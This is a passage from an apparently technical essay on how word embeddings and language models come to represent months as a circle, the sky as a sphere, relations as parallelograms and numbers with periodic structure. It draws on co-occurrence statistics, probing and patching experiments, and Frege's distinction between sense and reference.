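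The paper's abstract compares the deletion to removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. Removing those sentences would be slightly more drastic, because it would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words, which the experiment left unchanged. Each month still had 24,988 entries for words that are not months, and many of these contain information about the season. For example, "ski" co-occurs with December more than with August, and "beach" does the reverse.

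In a second experiment, Karkada and colleagues cut the matrix down to 22 words: the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months again formed a circle, even though the entries between them were still zero. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order, because number words aren't associated with any particular season.

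To find seasonal words, the researchers measured how strongly each word's vector aligned with each month's vector. They treated the twelve results as pulls toward the twelve positions on a clock face and added them up. The pulls cancel out for a word that goes equally with every month, while a winter word has a large net pull toward winter. The hundred words with the strongest net pull gave a very good reconstruction. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of words used, so using four times as many words about halved it. Randomly chosen words reduced the error more slowly.

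In the second experiment, the researchers picked the helpers using the month vectors and the order of the calendar, so it is not surprising that the helpers could restore that order. The deletion from the full matrix is better evidence, because nobody chose the other 24,988 words for their connection to the months.

### A variable behind the words

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences which words appear. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a season t(i) at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

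P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − t(i))]

The function g is highest at zero, falls off equally on both sides and averages zero over the year. A word is therefore more common than usual near its own season and less common far from it.

The model assumes that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of one another. The probability of seeing words i and j together at time t is then the product of their two probabilities. Averaging over the year gives

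P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + K(t(i) − t(j))]

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) × g(u + Δ) over all times u. The PMI of the two words is the logarithm of the bracket, so it depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The translation symmetry that the earlier derivation took as an assumption now follows from the model.

Suppose g is a cosine wave of height 0.5, so that each word is 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common half a year later. K is then a cosine wave of height 0.125. Two words that peak at the same time co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two that peak half a year apart co-occur 12.5% less often. This happens even if neither word influences the other, because the season affects how often both are used.

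### Why a few deleted entries hardly matter

The four seasons from the earlier example show how other words can restore a deleted circle. Suppose the text also contains n extra words for each season, such as "snow" for winter, and each relates to every word exactly as its season's name does. We then set all entries among the four season names to zero.

For the once-a-year cosine, the edited matrix has two eigenvectors. In the shared pattern, the season names and the extra words rise and fall together. In the correcting pattern, they move in opposite directions, and this cancels the similarities among the season names. Their eigenvalues are

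0.45 × [n ± √(n² + 4n)]

with the plus sign for the shared pattern. The sine works in the same way.

| Extra words per season | Shared pattern | Correcting pattern | Radius of the seasons' circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | −0.56 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9.82 | −0.82 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 90.89 | −0.89 | 0.66 |

Before the deletion, the radius was 0.67. The last column assumes that the embedding keeps the shared pattern and drops the correcting one, which happens if it has room only for the largest eigenvalues. The circle would remain even with room for both, because a single set of vectors cannot reproduce the negative eigenvalue that cancels it. The formula for word vectors uses the size of an eigenvalue and ignores its sign, so including the correcting pattern would multiply the radius by √2 and double the inner products among the season names. Keeping only the shared pattern brings those inner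 products closer to their original values. An embedding with 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words has to favour patterns that many words share, which suggests why the Wikipedia vectors came so close to the deleted entries.

The general argument relies on two standard matrix theorems. By Weyl's theorem, changing a matrix moves each eigenvalue by no more than the size of the change. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the eigenvectors turn only slightly if the change is small compared with the gaps between eigenvalues. In the latent-variable model, those gaps grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. The deletion's effect on the top eigenvectors therefore approaches zero as the number of seasonal words grows.

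Real text is about more than seasons, so Karkada and colleagues added yes-or-no attributes such as gender to the model. They showed that the circle remains if the attributes and the season affect co-occurrence independently. Word analogies such as the one about kings and queens still hold after a similar deletion.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues found the same link between months and seasonal words with a different method in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The month vectors formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed toward the months they co-occur with. This arrangement lets the presence of "December" help the network reconstruct "Christmas".

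But cyclic statistics don't always produce a circle. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with very few internal dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six or more dimensions placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve dimensions each feature had its own direction. A network seems to use the correlations only when it is constrained, for example by a shortage of dimensions or a training penalty on large weights.

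### What "May" adds

The latent-variable model gives each word a single season, which is wrong for "May". In Gemma 2, the word moves toward the circle over successive layers only when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, so its position depends on what it means in that prompt.

This doesn't require anything beyond statistics. When Storan and colleagues filtered out the verb "may", their simple word vectors also fitted the circle better. A language model may do something similar as it reads, using the word "month" in the prompt to separate the month May from the verb. A prompt that uses "may" as a verb would be a useful comparison, since the vector should then stay away from the circle.

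### The night sky in language models

The night sky is a harder test than the calendar because it has two dimensions, it wraps round in every direction, and its objects appear in print far less often than the months. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the sky in seven open models with between 32 and 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Andromeda Galaxy.

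They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about closeness in the sky, such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentioned coordinates. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and kept its top eight principal components. A linear regression then used these components to predict the object's position as a point on a sphere. They tested the regression by fitting it without one object, predicting that object's position, and repeating this for every object.

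In six of the seven models, the predictions at the best layers explained 65–85% of the variance in position (R²), with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees. Since a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, the predictions were usually in the right region of the sky but did not pick out individual stars.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the vectors might form a flat chart. Astronomers give positions in right ascension and declination, the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude. Right ascension jumps from 360° back to 0°, so a flat chart puts some neighbouring objects at opposite edges. The distances between the vectors showed no sign of this jump, which makes it unlikely that the models were just reproducing coordinates from star catalogues. A star's distance from Earth also had no consistent effect. The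 sphere encodes the direction in which someone on Earth would look to see an object.

The sphere depends heavily on the prompt, which makes it harder to say what it is for. With generic sentences such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. The top 32 contained a little, but it faded in later layers. The researchers had settled on their main prompts after noticing that questions about immediate neighbours worked better than more general ones, so the high scores were obtained under favourable conditions.

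Second, models can state positions far more accurately than the sphere encodes them. When the researchers asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most of the stars and other objects (excluding constellations) within one degree of their true positions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so for over 70% of them, although it was the one model without a clear sphere. It had presumably learned the coordinates in some other form. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what role the sphere plays and whether co-occurrence explains it.

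### Spherical harmonics and four old astronomy books

Storan and colleagues considered co-occurrence statistics for objects in the sky. If how often two objects occur together depends only on the angle between them, rotating the sky doesn't change the statistics. Their group theorem gives sines and cosines for a circle and the corresponding waves, called spherical harmonics, for a sphere.

These waves come in degrees. Degree 1 has three waves, which are simply an object's x, y and z coordinates, so plotting them gives a sphere. Degree 2 has five waves that vary more quickly across the sky, and degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1. The text determines the strength of each degree through

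c(ℓ) = ½ ∫ C(s) P(ℓ, s) ds, for s from −1 to 1

where s is the cosine of the angle between two objects, C(s) is their entry in M*, and P(ℓ, s) is a standard function called a Legendre polynomial. Each wave has size √c(ℓ).

The theory therefore predicts a sphere in the first components and finer waves in the later ones, like the ripples in the circle of months. Storan and colleagues present this as a correction, arguing that the representation is made of spherical harmonics and is not a sphere. The two descriptions are compatible, since the degree-1 harmonics form a sphere and the higher-degree ones add finer bends.

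In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four components were mostly degree 1, the next four were mostly degree 2, and degree 3 followed. The theory predicts three components of degree 1 and five of degree 2. The first group probably has an extra component because the strongest component mainly separates stars from constellations. The mean cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2. When the researchers shuffled the objects, these values were 0.12 and 0.17. The degrees appeared in the expected order in five of the seven models.

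The symmetry is only approximate, however. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects accounted for 49% of the variation in the inner products of their vectors. The highest figure for any model was 58%, and the figure for gpt-oss-120b was 7%.

To see whether text alone could produce the sphere, Storan and colleagues started with 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with true closeness in the sky. The four books, which include *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907) and *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888), total 131,000 tokens. Such books guide the reader from one object to a nearby one. The researchers counted two objects as co-occurring if they appeared within 30 tokens of each other, and built M* for the 39 objects with enough mentions. They then compared its top three components with the objects' true positions. The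 mean cosine was 0.55 and the median 0.68, compared with a mean of 0.22 for shuffled objects. Degree 2 was barely detectable, at 0.39 against 0.27.

The researchers chose these books because their counts matched the sky, so the match is partly a result of that choice. About one of the 24 would be expected to pass their 5% threshold by chance. Four passed, some by a wide margin, so the pattern in these books is probably real. But it is not a general feature of writing that mentions stars. In text8, the Wikipedia sample they used for the months, the correlation was only 0.01, partly because names such as "Mimosa" and "Peacock" usually refer to other things there.

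Storan and colleagues suggest that the language model's sphere is sharper because the model was trained on more text. They simulated larger collections of text with the same underlying statistics and found that 32 to 64 times as much text, or about 4 to 8 million tokens, would match Mistral Large 2. That is a small amount for a large model. The simulation shows that this explanation is feasible, but not that the model learned the sky this way. It also doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120b lacks a clear sphere, or why the sphere almost vanishes when the prompt is about temperature. A word embedding has one vector for "Sirius" whatever the question, so the theory would need to explain how a model selects the relevant statistics.

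### Word associations or facts about the world

These results support the deflationary reading's claim that the geometry comes from text statistics. Counting words is enough to put the months in a circle and 39 celestial objects roughly in their places, without any network that understands seasons or stars. But the results also rule out the cruder claim that the circle reflects only how often the months' names occur together. The months stay in a circle because many other words vary in use with the time of year, as people write about snow, harvests and holidays that recur every year.

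Barenholtz (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the two interpretations with probes. *World Properties without World Models* reuses the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's study, but replaces the language model's internal vectors with ordinary word vectors, averaged over the words in each name. Linear probes on these averages predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and the figures' years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 to 0.91 for Meta's language model Llama 2.

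Most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. All the methods ordered items poorly within a country or century. Much of the rest of the advantage came from identifying which place or person a name referred to. Vectors that Barenholtz learned separately for each Wikipedia article, which avoid this ambiguity, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates. He concludes that a successful probe cannot distinguish a representation of a property from information already present in word associations.

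That conclusion is right about probes, but both possibilities could be true. If French towns share vocabulary because they are in France, their word associations carry information about where they are. The more useful result is that this information is coarse. A model could place towns by country without having anything like a map of each country. The same may be true of the sky, since an error of 12 to 21 degrees is about what you might expect from a model that encoded only each star's constellation and which constellations are neighbours. Measuring how well the vectors order the stars within a single constellation would help settle this.

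### Tracking a variable and presenting a thing

Tree rings track rainfall because rainfall affects their width. Nobody would say that a tree ring presents a wet summer to the tree in a certain way. The circle of months likewise tracks the time of year, through text, but that alone doesn't make a month's position a mode of presentation.

In the latent-variable model, the PMI of two words depends only on their seasons. If "December" and a single-word synonym for it have the same season, they will have the same PMI with every other word, and so the same vector. The more closely a geometry tracks the variable and nothing else, the less it can distinguish two expressions that present the same thing differently. Any difference in sense would have to come from other patterns in the text.

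The sky experiments could not have detected such a difference. Storan and colleagues merged all the names of an object before counting, so "Polaris" and "the North Star" count toward the same row. This is reasonable when the aim is to recover positions, but it removes the cases Frege's puzzle is about. Venus was also not among the 188 objects, and as a planet it has no fixed place among the stars.

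Still, the sphere shows the sky as it looks from Earth. The models put two stars side by side because they look close together, even though they may be hundreds of light years apart. This vantage point comes from the people who wrote about the sky. But every name on the sphere shares it, so it cannot explain why two names for one object would differ in cognitive significance.

Statistics could separate two such names if people use them in different circumstances. "The morning star" presumably occurs more often near "dawn", and "the evening star" near "dusk". If the latent variable were the time of day, the two phrases would have different positions even though both refer to Venus. The geometry would then reflect when Venus is visible under each name. That timing is part of how the planet appears to people, and it is why the ancients gave it two names.

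## Relations as parallelograms

"Paris" and "the capital of France" refer to the same city, but the description presents it through its relation to a country. Someone who knows Paris well could still learn something from "Paris is the capital of France". A position on the circle of months encodes only a time of year, so it doesn't present the month through a relation to something else.

Pairs of word vectors seem closer to being a way of presenting things. Researchers call the step from one word's vector to another's an offset. If the offset from "France" to "Paris" is nearly the same as the offset from "China" to "Beijing", the four vectors nearly form a parallelogram, and the shared offset may encode the relation "capital of". Adding it to "France" would then resemble building the description "the capital of France" from its parts. The parallelogram is therefore the most promising of the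 shapes for anyone who thinks of a sense as a description that the referent satisfies.

### Equal ratios give equal offsets

Suppose "throne" is eight times as frequent near "king" as near "man". Write p(throne | king) for the probability that a word near "king" is "throne". The PMI of the two words is the logarithm of p(throne | king) / p(throne), so when we subtract one PMI from another, p(throne) cancels:

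PMI(throne, king) − PMI(throne, man) = log [p(throne | king) / p(throne | man)] = log 8

If "throne" is also eight times as frequent near "queen" as near "woman", the difference for that pair is log 8 too. Other context words can have other ratios. The word "the" might have a ratio of 1, as long as it has the same ratio for both pairs. When this holds for every context word x, and the inner products of the vectors reproduce the PMI exactly, then

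(king − man − queen + woman) · x = 0

for every word x in the vocabulary. If the word vectors extend in every direction of the space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. So king − man equals queen − woman, and the four words form a parallelogram.

The ratio argument requires exact ratios and an exact factorization, and real embeddings have neither. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the parallelogram from PMI with explicit error terms. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions under which the parallelogram holds for vectors like those of word2vec. One condition is that a quantity combining a pair's PMI with its joint probability must be the same for every pair in the relation, which suggests that how often "king" and "queen" occur with each other matters. The ratio argument also does not explain why the ratios should match.

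### Attributes that multiply

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain the matching ratios by treating each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine. They assume that each attribute affects a word's co-occurrences independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence ratio R by 1 + s if they share the same value and by 1 − s if they don't, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

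If "throne" counts as a royal word, its ratio between "king" and "man" is (1 + s)/(1 − s), where s is the strength of royalty. A strength of 7/9 gives a ratio of exactly 8. Gender cancels because "king" and "man" have the same gender, so the ratio between "queen" and "woman" is also 8. Giving "throne" a gender may seem odd, and an extension of the model allows a neutral value.

Because the factors multiply, the table of ratios has a Kronecker structure. We can build it from the two-by-two table for royalty by replacing each entry with that entry times the whole two-by-two table for gender. The eigenvectors of the large table are then products of the eigenvectors of the small ones, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues.

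Take a strength of 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender. "Man" and "woman" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.64 × 0.75 = 1.23. Factorizing the full table gives these coordinates:

| | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| King | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

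With only the first two coordinates, "king" and "queen" are at the same point, so no analogy can separate them. With three, king − man + woman is (1, 0.8, 0.5), which is exactly "queen". Adding the fourth breaks the match, because the sum's fourth coordinate is −1.2 and that of "queen" is 0.4. In a larger vocabulary, the product of two strong attributes can have a bigger eigenvalue than a single weak one, so an embedding may include coordinates that disrupt analogies before it has all the useful ones.

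Taking logarithms removes this problem. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the PMI table contains a constant and one pattern for each attribute, and none for their products. The parallelograms are then exact whatever the strengths. M* approximates PMI, so it should keep most of this structure. Karkada and colleagues present this result for discrete attributes as the counterpart of their own, in which a continuous variable such as the time of year produces curves instead of parallelograms.

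The Wikipedia counts fit the model in some important ways. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the logarithm of the ratio were more accurate than vectors built from the raw ratio, and that their accuracy levelled off as the number of coordinates grew. An earlier theory placed meanings in a space with no preferred directions, which would make the leading eigenvalues of the PMI table equal. In the Wikipedia table these eigenvalues are widely spread, as expected if some attributes affect word choice more than others.

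The model also works when most combinations of attributes have no word, as in real language. Twelve attributes allow 4,096 combinations. When the researchers kept a random 15% of the simulated words and added noise to the counts, the analogies still worked very well. They acknowledge that the model does not account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form a hierarchy.

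Explaining capitals with the model requires more than explaining kings and queens. One attribute could separate cities from countries, and the offset encodes that difference. But for "Paris" to be paired with "France", it would also have to match "France", and no other country, on enough of the remaining attributes.

### Removing the pairs from the text

The model predicts that parallelograms, like the circle of months, remain when the entries for the pairs themselves are missing. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) had already tested this on real text in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* by deleting sentences and retraining word2vec.

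Their main source was a 3-billion-token collection of web text, and they trained on 80% of it. For each relation, they removed every sentence that contained both words of any known pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal". In a stricter version, they removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, so "Lisbon" could not appear with "Spain" or "Madrid" either. They then tested the retrained vectors on analogies from two collections, Google and BATS. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers.

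| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Any two listed words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| US cities and states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 |
| Nationalities (Greece, Greek) | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Google average | 51.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 |
| BATS average | 18.3 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

Removing sentences also makes the words rarer, which could itself lower the scores. To control for this, the researchers replaced each removed sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair. The Google average was almost the same as before, at 43.9%. The pattern was similar when they trained on Wikipedia, where the average fell from 59.0% to 52.0%.

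Chiang and colleagues call the loss marginal and conclude that embeddings infer relations from features of the individual words. That fits the averages, but world capitals lost over a third of their correct answers. One of the errors suggests why. Given Australia, Canberra and Spain, the vectors trained without the pairs ranked Barcelona and Valencia first and second, and Madrid fifth. The arithmetic still led from a country to its cities, but it no longer ranked the capital first. Across all the world capitals questions, the right capital was among the ten nearest words in 66% of cases, about twice as often as it came first.

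### Weaknesses of the analogy test

The test behind these scores has a questionable rule. It computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector points in the most similar direction, but it excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without the exclusion. The nearest word was the one to which the offset (woman − man) had been added, here "king", in 93% of cases, and the other word with a plus sign, here "woman", in another 5%.

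Linzen also tried answering without any offset, by choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word. This solved 70% of the questions about plurals, presumably because "bananas" is close to "banana". Moving in the direction opposite to the offset still solved 45%. The full method did better than these baselines in every category, but part of its success did not depend on parallel offsets.

The method's accuracy also depends on the direction of the relation. It was right 90% of the time when going from a well-known capital to its country, but only 53% of the time when going from the country to the capital, although the two offsets differ only in sign. Someone who looks for the sense of "the capital of France" in the offset needs the less accurate direction, from country to capital.

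*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found that accuracy fell as the answer's vector got further from those of the input words. It also noted that the exclusion rule sometimes forbids the right answer. Snow is to white as sugar is to white, for example, but the rule excludes "white" because it is an input word. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared offsets with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and found that offsets capture some relations better than others.

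The offsets could be regular even if the analogy test is a bad measure of them, so Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured them directly. They separated two properties that the test does not distinguish. Offsets from countries to capitals may be roughly parallel just because country names occupy one region of the space and city names another. The offset from "France" to "Beijing" would then fit the pattern as well as the one from "France" to "Paris". The vectors encode which capital belongs to which country only if the offsets between true pairs are more parallel than those between mismatched pairs.

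They computed the average cosine between the offsets in each relation, then shuffled the second words among the pairs and computed it again. They also calculated a pairing score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs exceeds one from the shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means that the pairing makes no difference. The results for word2vec, averaged over the relations of each type, were:

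| Type of relation | Cosine, true pairs | Cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (bake, baker) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Even the true offsets are far from parallel, since a cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73°. For facts about the world, the offsets are only slightly parallel, and most of that parallelism remains after shuffling. The offsets mainly encode the difference between two classes of word, and only slightly encode which words are paired. This row also covers relations such as animals and their sounds, so capitals alone may do better. Other embeddings had somewhat better pairing scores on these facts. GloVe, another method based on word counts, scored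 0.623, and Numberbatch, which also uses a database of general knowledge, scored 0.674.

These results are compatible with the derivation from attributes. Gender and number divide a large part of the vocabulary in two, and many context words vary with them. A country has to be matched to its capital through whatever is distinctive about that country, and there is much less text about that.

### Offsets inside a language model

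GPT-2's token embedding table scored 0.513 for facts about the world, which is close to chance. But a transformer's layers can then modify these vectors in the residual stream. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) presents evidence that GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, adds something like a "capital of" offset there.

A model normally converts the residual stream into a predicted token only after the last layer. The researchers applied the same conversion after every layer. When the question was about the capital of Poland, the top prediction was "Poland" in the middle layers and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19. The change came from that layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately and adds its output to the stream.

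They saved that output vector and used it in unrelated text. One prompt, which contained no hint about capitals, repeated the words "table mug free China", leading the model to predict "China" again. When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the top prediction became "Beijing".

The method worked much less reliably across the whole set of countries and territories. The correct capital city became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalising vector again worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and the past tense had weaker effects.

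Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only in one-to-one relations, and not in relations such as country to official language, where several countries share an answer. Models also did not seem to use it when they could copy the answer from the prompt. Removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced its accuracy on questions about the colours of objects by 17% when it could copy the answer exactly, and by 73% when it had to capitalise the colour word.

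The patching experiment is evidence against the deflationary claim about use, at least for this model and these relations, because inserting the vector changed the answer in the predicted way. The shared vector seems to favour capitals in general, and the country determines which one. The same vector went into every prompt, so the information that selected Beijing must have come from the rest of the model's state, which included the representation of China. This fits with the right capital already being a fairly strong candidate before the intervention, typically ranked about tenth.

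*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) helps explain why such arithmetic often fails on a model's full internal vectors. A model's representation of "boat" also has to include facts about the word, such as that it begins with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The paper argues that arithmetic on meanings works only within a subspace, a restricted set of directions, that carries semantic information. Arithmetic on spelling, such as finding a word's first letter, also became much more accurate when the researchers used attention heads that handle tokens as strings, rather than the full vectors. Low scores for offsets in raw vectors may therefore underestimate how regularly a model encodes relations.

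### How the capital of France is presented

An offset that many pairs share cannot present Paris by itself, since it contributes equally to presenting Beijing and Warsaw. At most, it could correspond to the incomplete phrase "the capital of". Frege, in his 1891 lecture "Function and Concept", divided "the capital of the German Empire" into this incomplete part and a name that completes it. His division at least fits what Merullo and colleagues found, which was a general vector for the relation and a separate representation of the country.

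But the parallelogram is a flawed model of sense, and the flaw would be worst if the geometry were exact. Suppose adding the capital-of offset to the vector for "France" gave exactly the vector for "Paris". Then "the capital of France" and "Paris" would have the same vector, and nothing in it could explain why it is informative to learn that Paris is the capital of France. Any other description of Paris built from an exact offset, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", would also have that vector.

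The arithmetic resembles Frege's account of reference more than his account of sense, in that the end point does not show how it was reached. The function "the capital of" gives Berlin when applied to the German Empire, but the city does not show which description led to it. The sense of the description keeps its parts, because nobody can grasp it without thinking of the German Empire. When two descriptions lead to the same point, any difference in presentation would therefore have to be in the starting vector and the offset.

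Unlike a word embedding, a language model's residual stream may retain information about how the model arrived at a word. The stream is a running sum, so whatever made the model predict "Poland" in the middle layers may still be in it after the prediction changes to "Warsaw". A prompt that contains the name "Warsaw" need not produce the same sum. The two states could therefore lead to the same next word but provide different information to later layers.

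## Token frequency, tokenization and network design as sources of periodic structure

The circle of months and the king–queen parallelogram depend on which words occur near each other. The Fourier spikes in number embeddings don't require this information, since they also appear in a list of how often each number occurs. But *Convergent Evolution* found that a simple classifier often can't read a number's last digit from embeddings with these spikes.

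### Round numbers in the counts

The study uses the numbers from 0 to 999 because Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer gives each one a single token. To measure the strength of a period such as 10, the researchers multiply the embeddings by a wave that repeats every ten numbers and add up the results. The squared length of this sum is the power at that period. At a spike, the power is clearly higher than at neighbouring frequencies.

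Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every pretrained model examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, language models of other designs, and two older kinds of word embedding, GloVe and FastText. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the same frequencies in all the language models it surveyed.

People's preference for round numbers would explain much of this. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more frequent than other numbers of similar size. A speaker may say that 100 people came to a lecture when 99 did, but hardly anyone would say 103 when 100 did. Customs add to the effect, since shops sell things in packs of ten and people celebrate 25th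 and 50th anniversaries.

In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) counted the words for 1 to 99 in Google's collection of books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly with the square of the number. Multiples of 10 exceeded their expected frequency the most, followed by multiples of 5, 3 and 2, while multiples of 7 were no more frequent than expected. In all six languages 24 was more common than 26, which Pajot and colleagues attribute to 24's simpler factors.

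A preference for multiples of ten would be enough to produce all three spikes. Suppose every tenth number occurs a little more often and all the others are equally common. The counts then repeat every ten numbers, but a single smooth wave of period 10 can't reproduce their sharp peaks, so shorter waves must contribute too. The Fourier transform of the counts has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Spikes at 5 and 2 are therefore no evidence that writers or models treat multiples of five or even numbers separately.

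Frequency also seems to affect what models can do with numbers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) asked GPT-4 to count the items in lists. GPT-4 was more accurate when the right answer was a common number such as 100 than a rarer one such as 83, and its accuracy was more closely related to how common the number was than to how large it was. The experiment did not examine embeddings, so it doesn't show that the spikes are linked to these errors.

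### Spikes and readable digits

Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 10, such as 7, 17 and 27, form a remainder class. Division by 2 gives two classes, the even and odd numbers. The classes are linearly separable if a linear probe can sort the embeddings into them. *Convergent Evolution* uses "spectral convergence" for the appearance of spikes in different systems and "geometric convergence" for the appearance of linearly separable classes.

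The paper scores its probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing. With T classes of equal size,

kappa = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A kappa of 0% means chance accuracy and 100% means perfect accuracy. Random guessing gets the last digit right 10% of the time, so a kappa of 85.4% corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

The researchers trained three networks on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text: a transformer with about 300 million parameters, a Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM. The last two both read text in order and update a running memory, but Gated DeltaNet is a more recent design. All three developed the usual spikes. On last digits, the transformer reached a kappa of 85% and Gated DeltaNet 78%. The LSTM and the bare list of number frequencies stayed at chance, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

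### Why a spike is not enough

A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. Each of the ten remainder classes has an average embedding. The mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average, multiplied by the number of embeddings, equals the total power at period 10 and the faster waves that fit evenly into it. This power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but not how much the embeddings of numbers in the same class differ.

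If the power is zero, the class averages are all equal, and the paper concludes that no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of logistic regression, which the paper uses, but not of every linear classifier. Suppose three even numbers have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have the embedding 0. Both averages are 0, but a cutoff at −0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly. Perfect separation does require different averages, because each class's average must lie on that class's side of the boundary.

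The theorem's other half is that the power can be as large as we like while a linear probe barely beats chance. The proof uses an embedding with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

For the numbers from 0 to 99, r is the last digit and m is the tens digit. With A = 1, changing B gives these results:

| B | Range of numbers ending in 7 | Best accuracy of a linear probe | Power at period 10 | Power at the two neighbouring frequencies |
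|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 to 7.9 | 100% | 262 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| 1 | 7 to 16 | 19% | 262 | 3.2 and 2.2 |
| 10 | 7 to 97 | 19% | 262 | 321 and 218 |

When B is 0.1, the embeddings of numbers ending in 7 stop at 7.9 and those of numbers ending in 8 begin at 8.0, so nine cutoffs separate all ten final digits. When B is 1, the numbers 29, 38, 47, 56, 65, 74, 83 and 92 all have the embedding 11, so no classifier can tell them apart. Increasing B doesn't change the power at period 10, because it moves all ten class averages by the same amount.

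When B is 10, the embedding is n, so the numbers lie on a line. The power at period 10 is still 262, but neighbouring frequencies are about as strong, so a plot would show no spike. B = 1 is the better warning because it produces an obvious spike even though the digits are unreadable.

Embeddings in the trained networks have 1,024 coordinates, so a probe can search for a direction along which the class averages differ a lot and members of the same class differ little. The highest ratio of between-class to within-class variation was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. In the LSTM, differences between numbers with the same last digit are much larger than the periodic signal.

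### What the text has to contain

The researchers retrained the transformer on altered versions of the same text to find out what makes digits readable. Some versions limited how many tokens or numbers the network could use at once, and others replaced the numbers.

| Change | What it removes | Kappa for last digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
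| At most two numbers in view | Most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| One number in view | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
| 64 tokens in view | Distant context | 72.0 |
| Two tokens in view | All context except one neighbour | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for runs from other documents | Links between numbers and their text | 28.8 |
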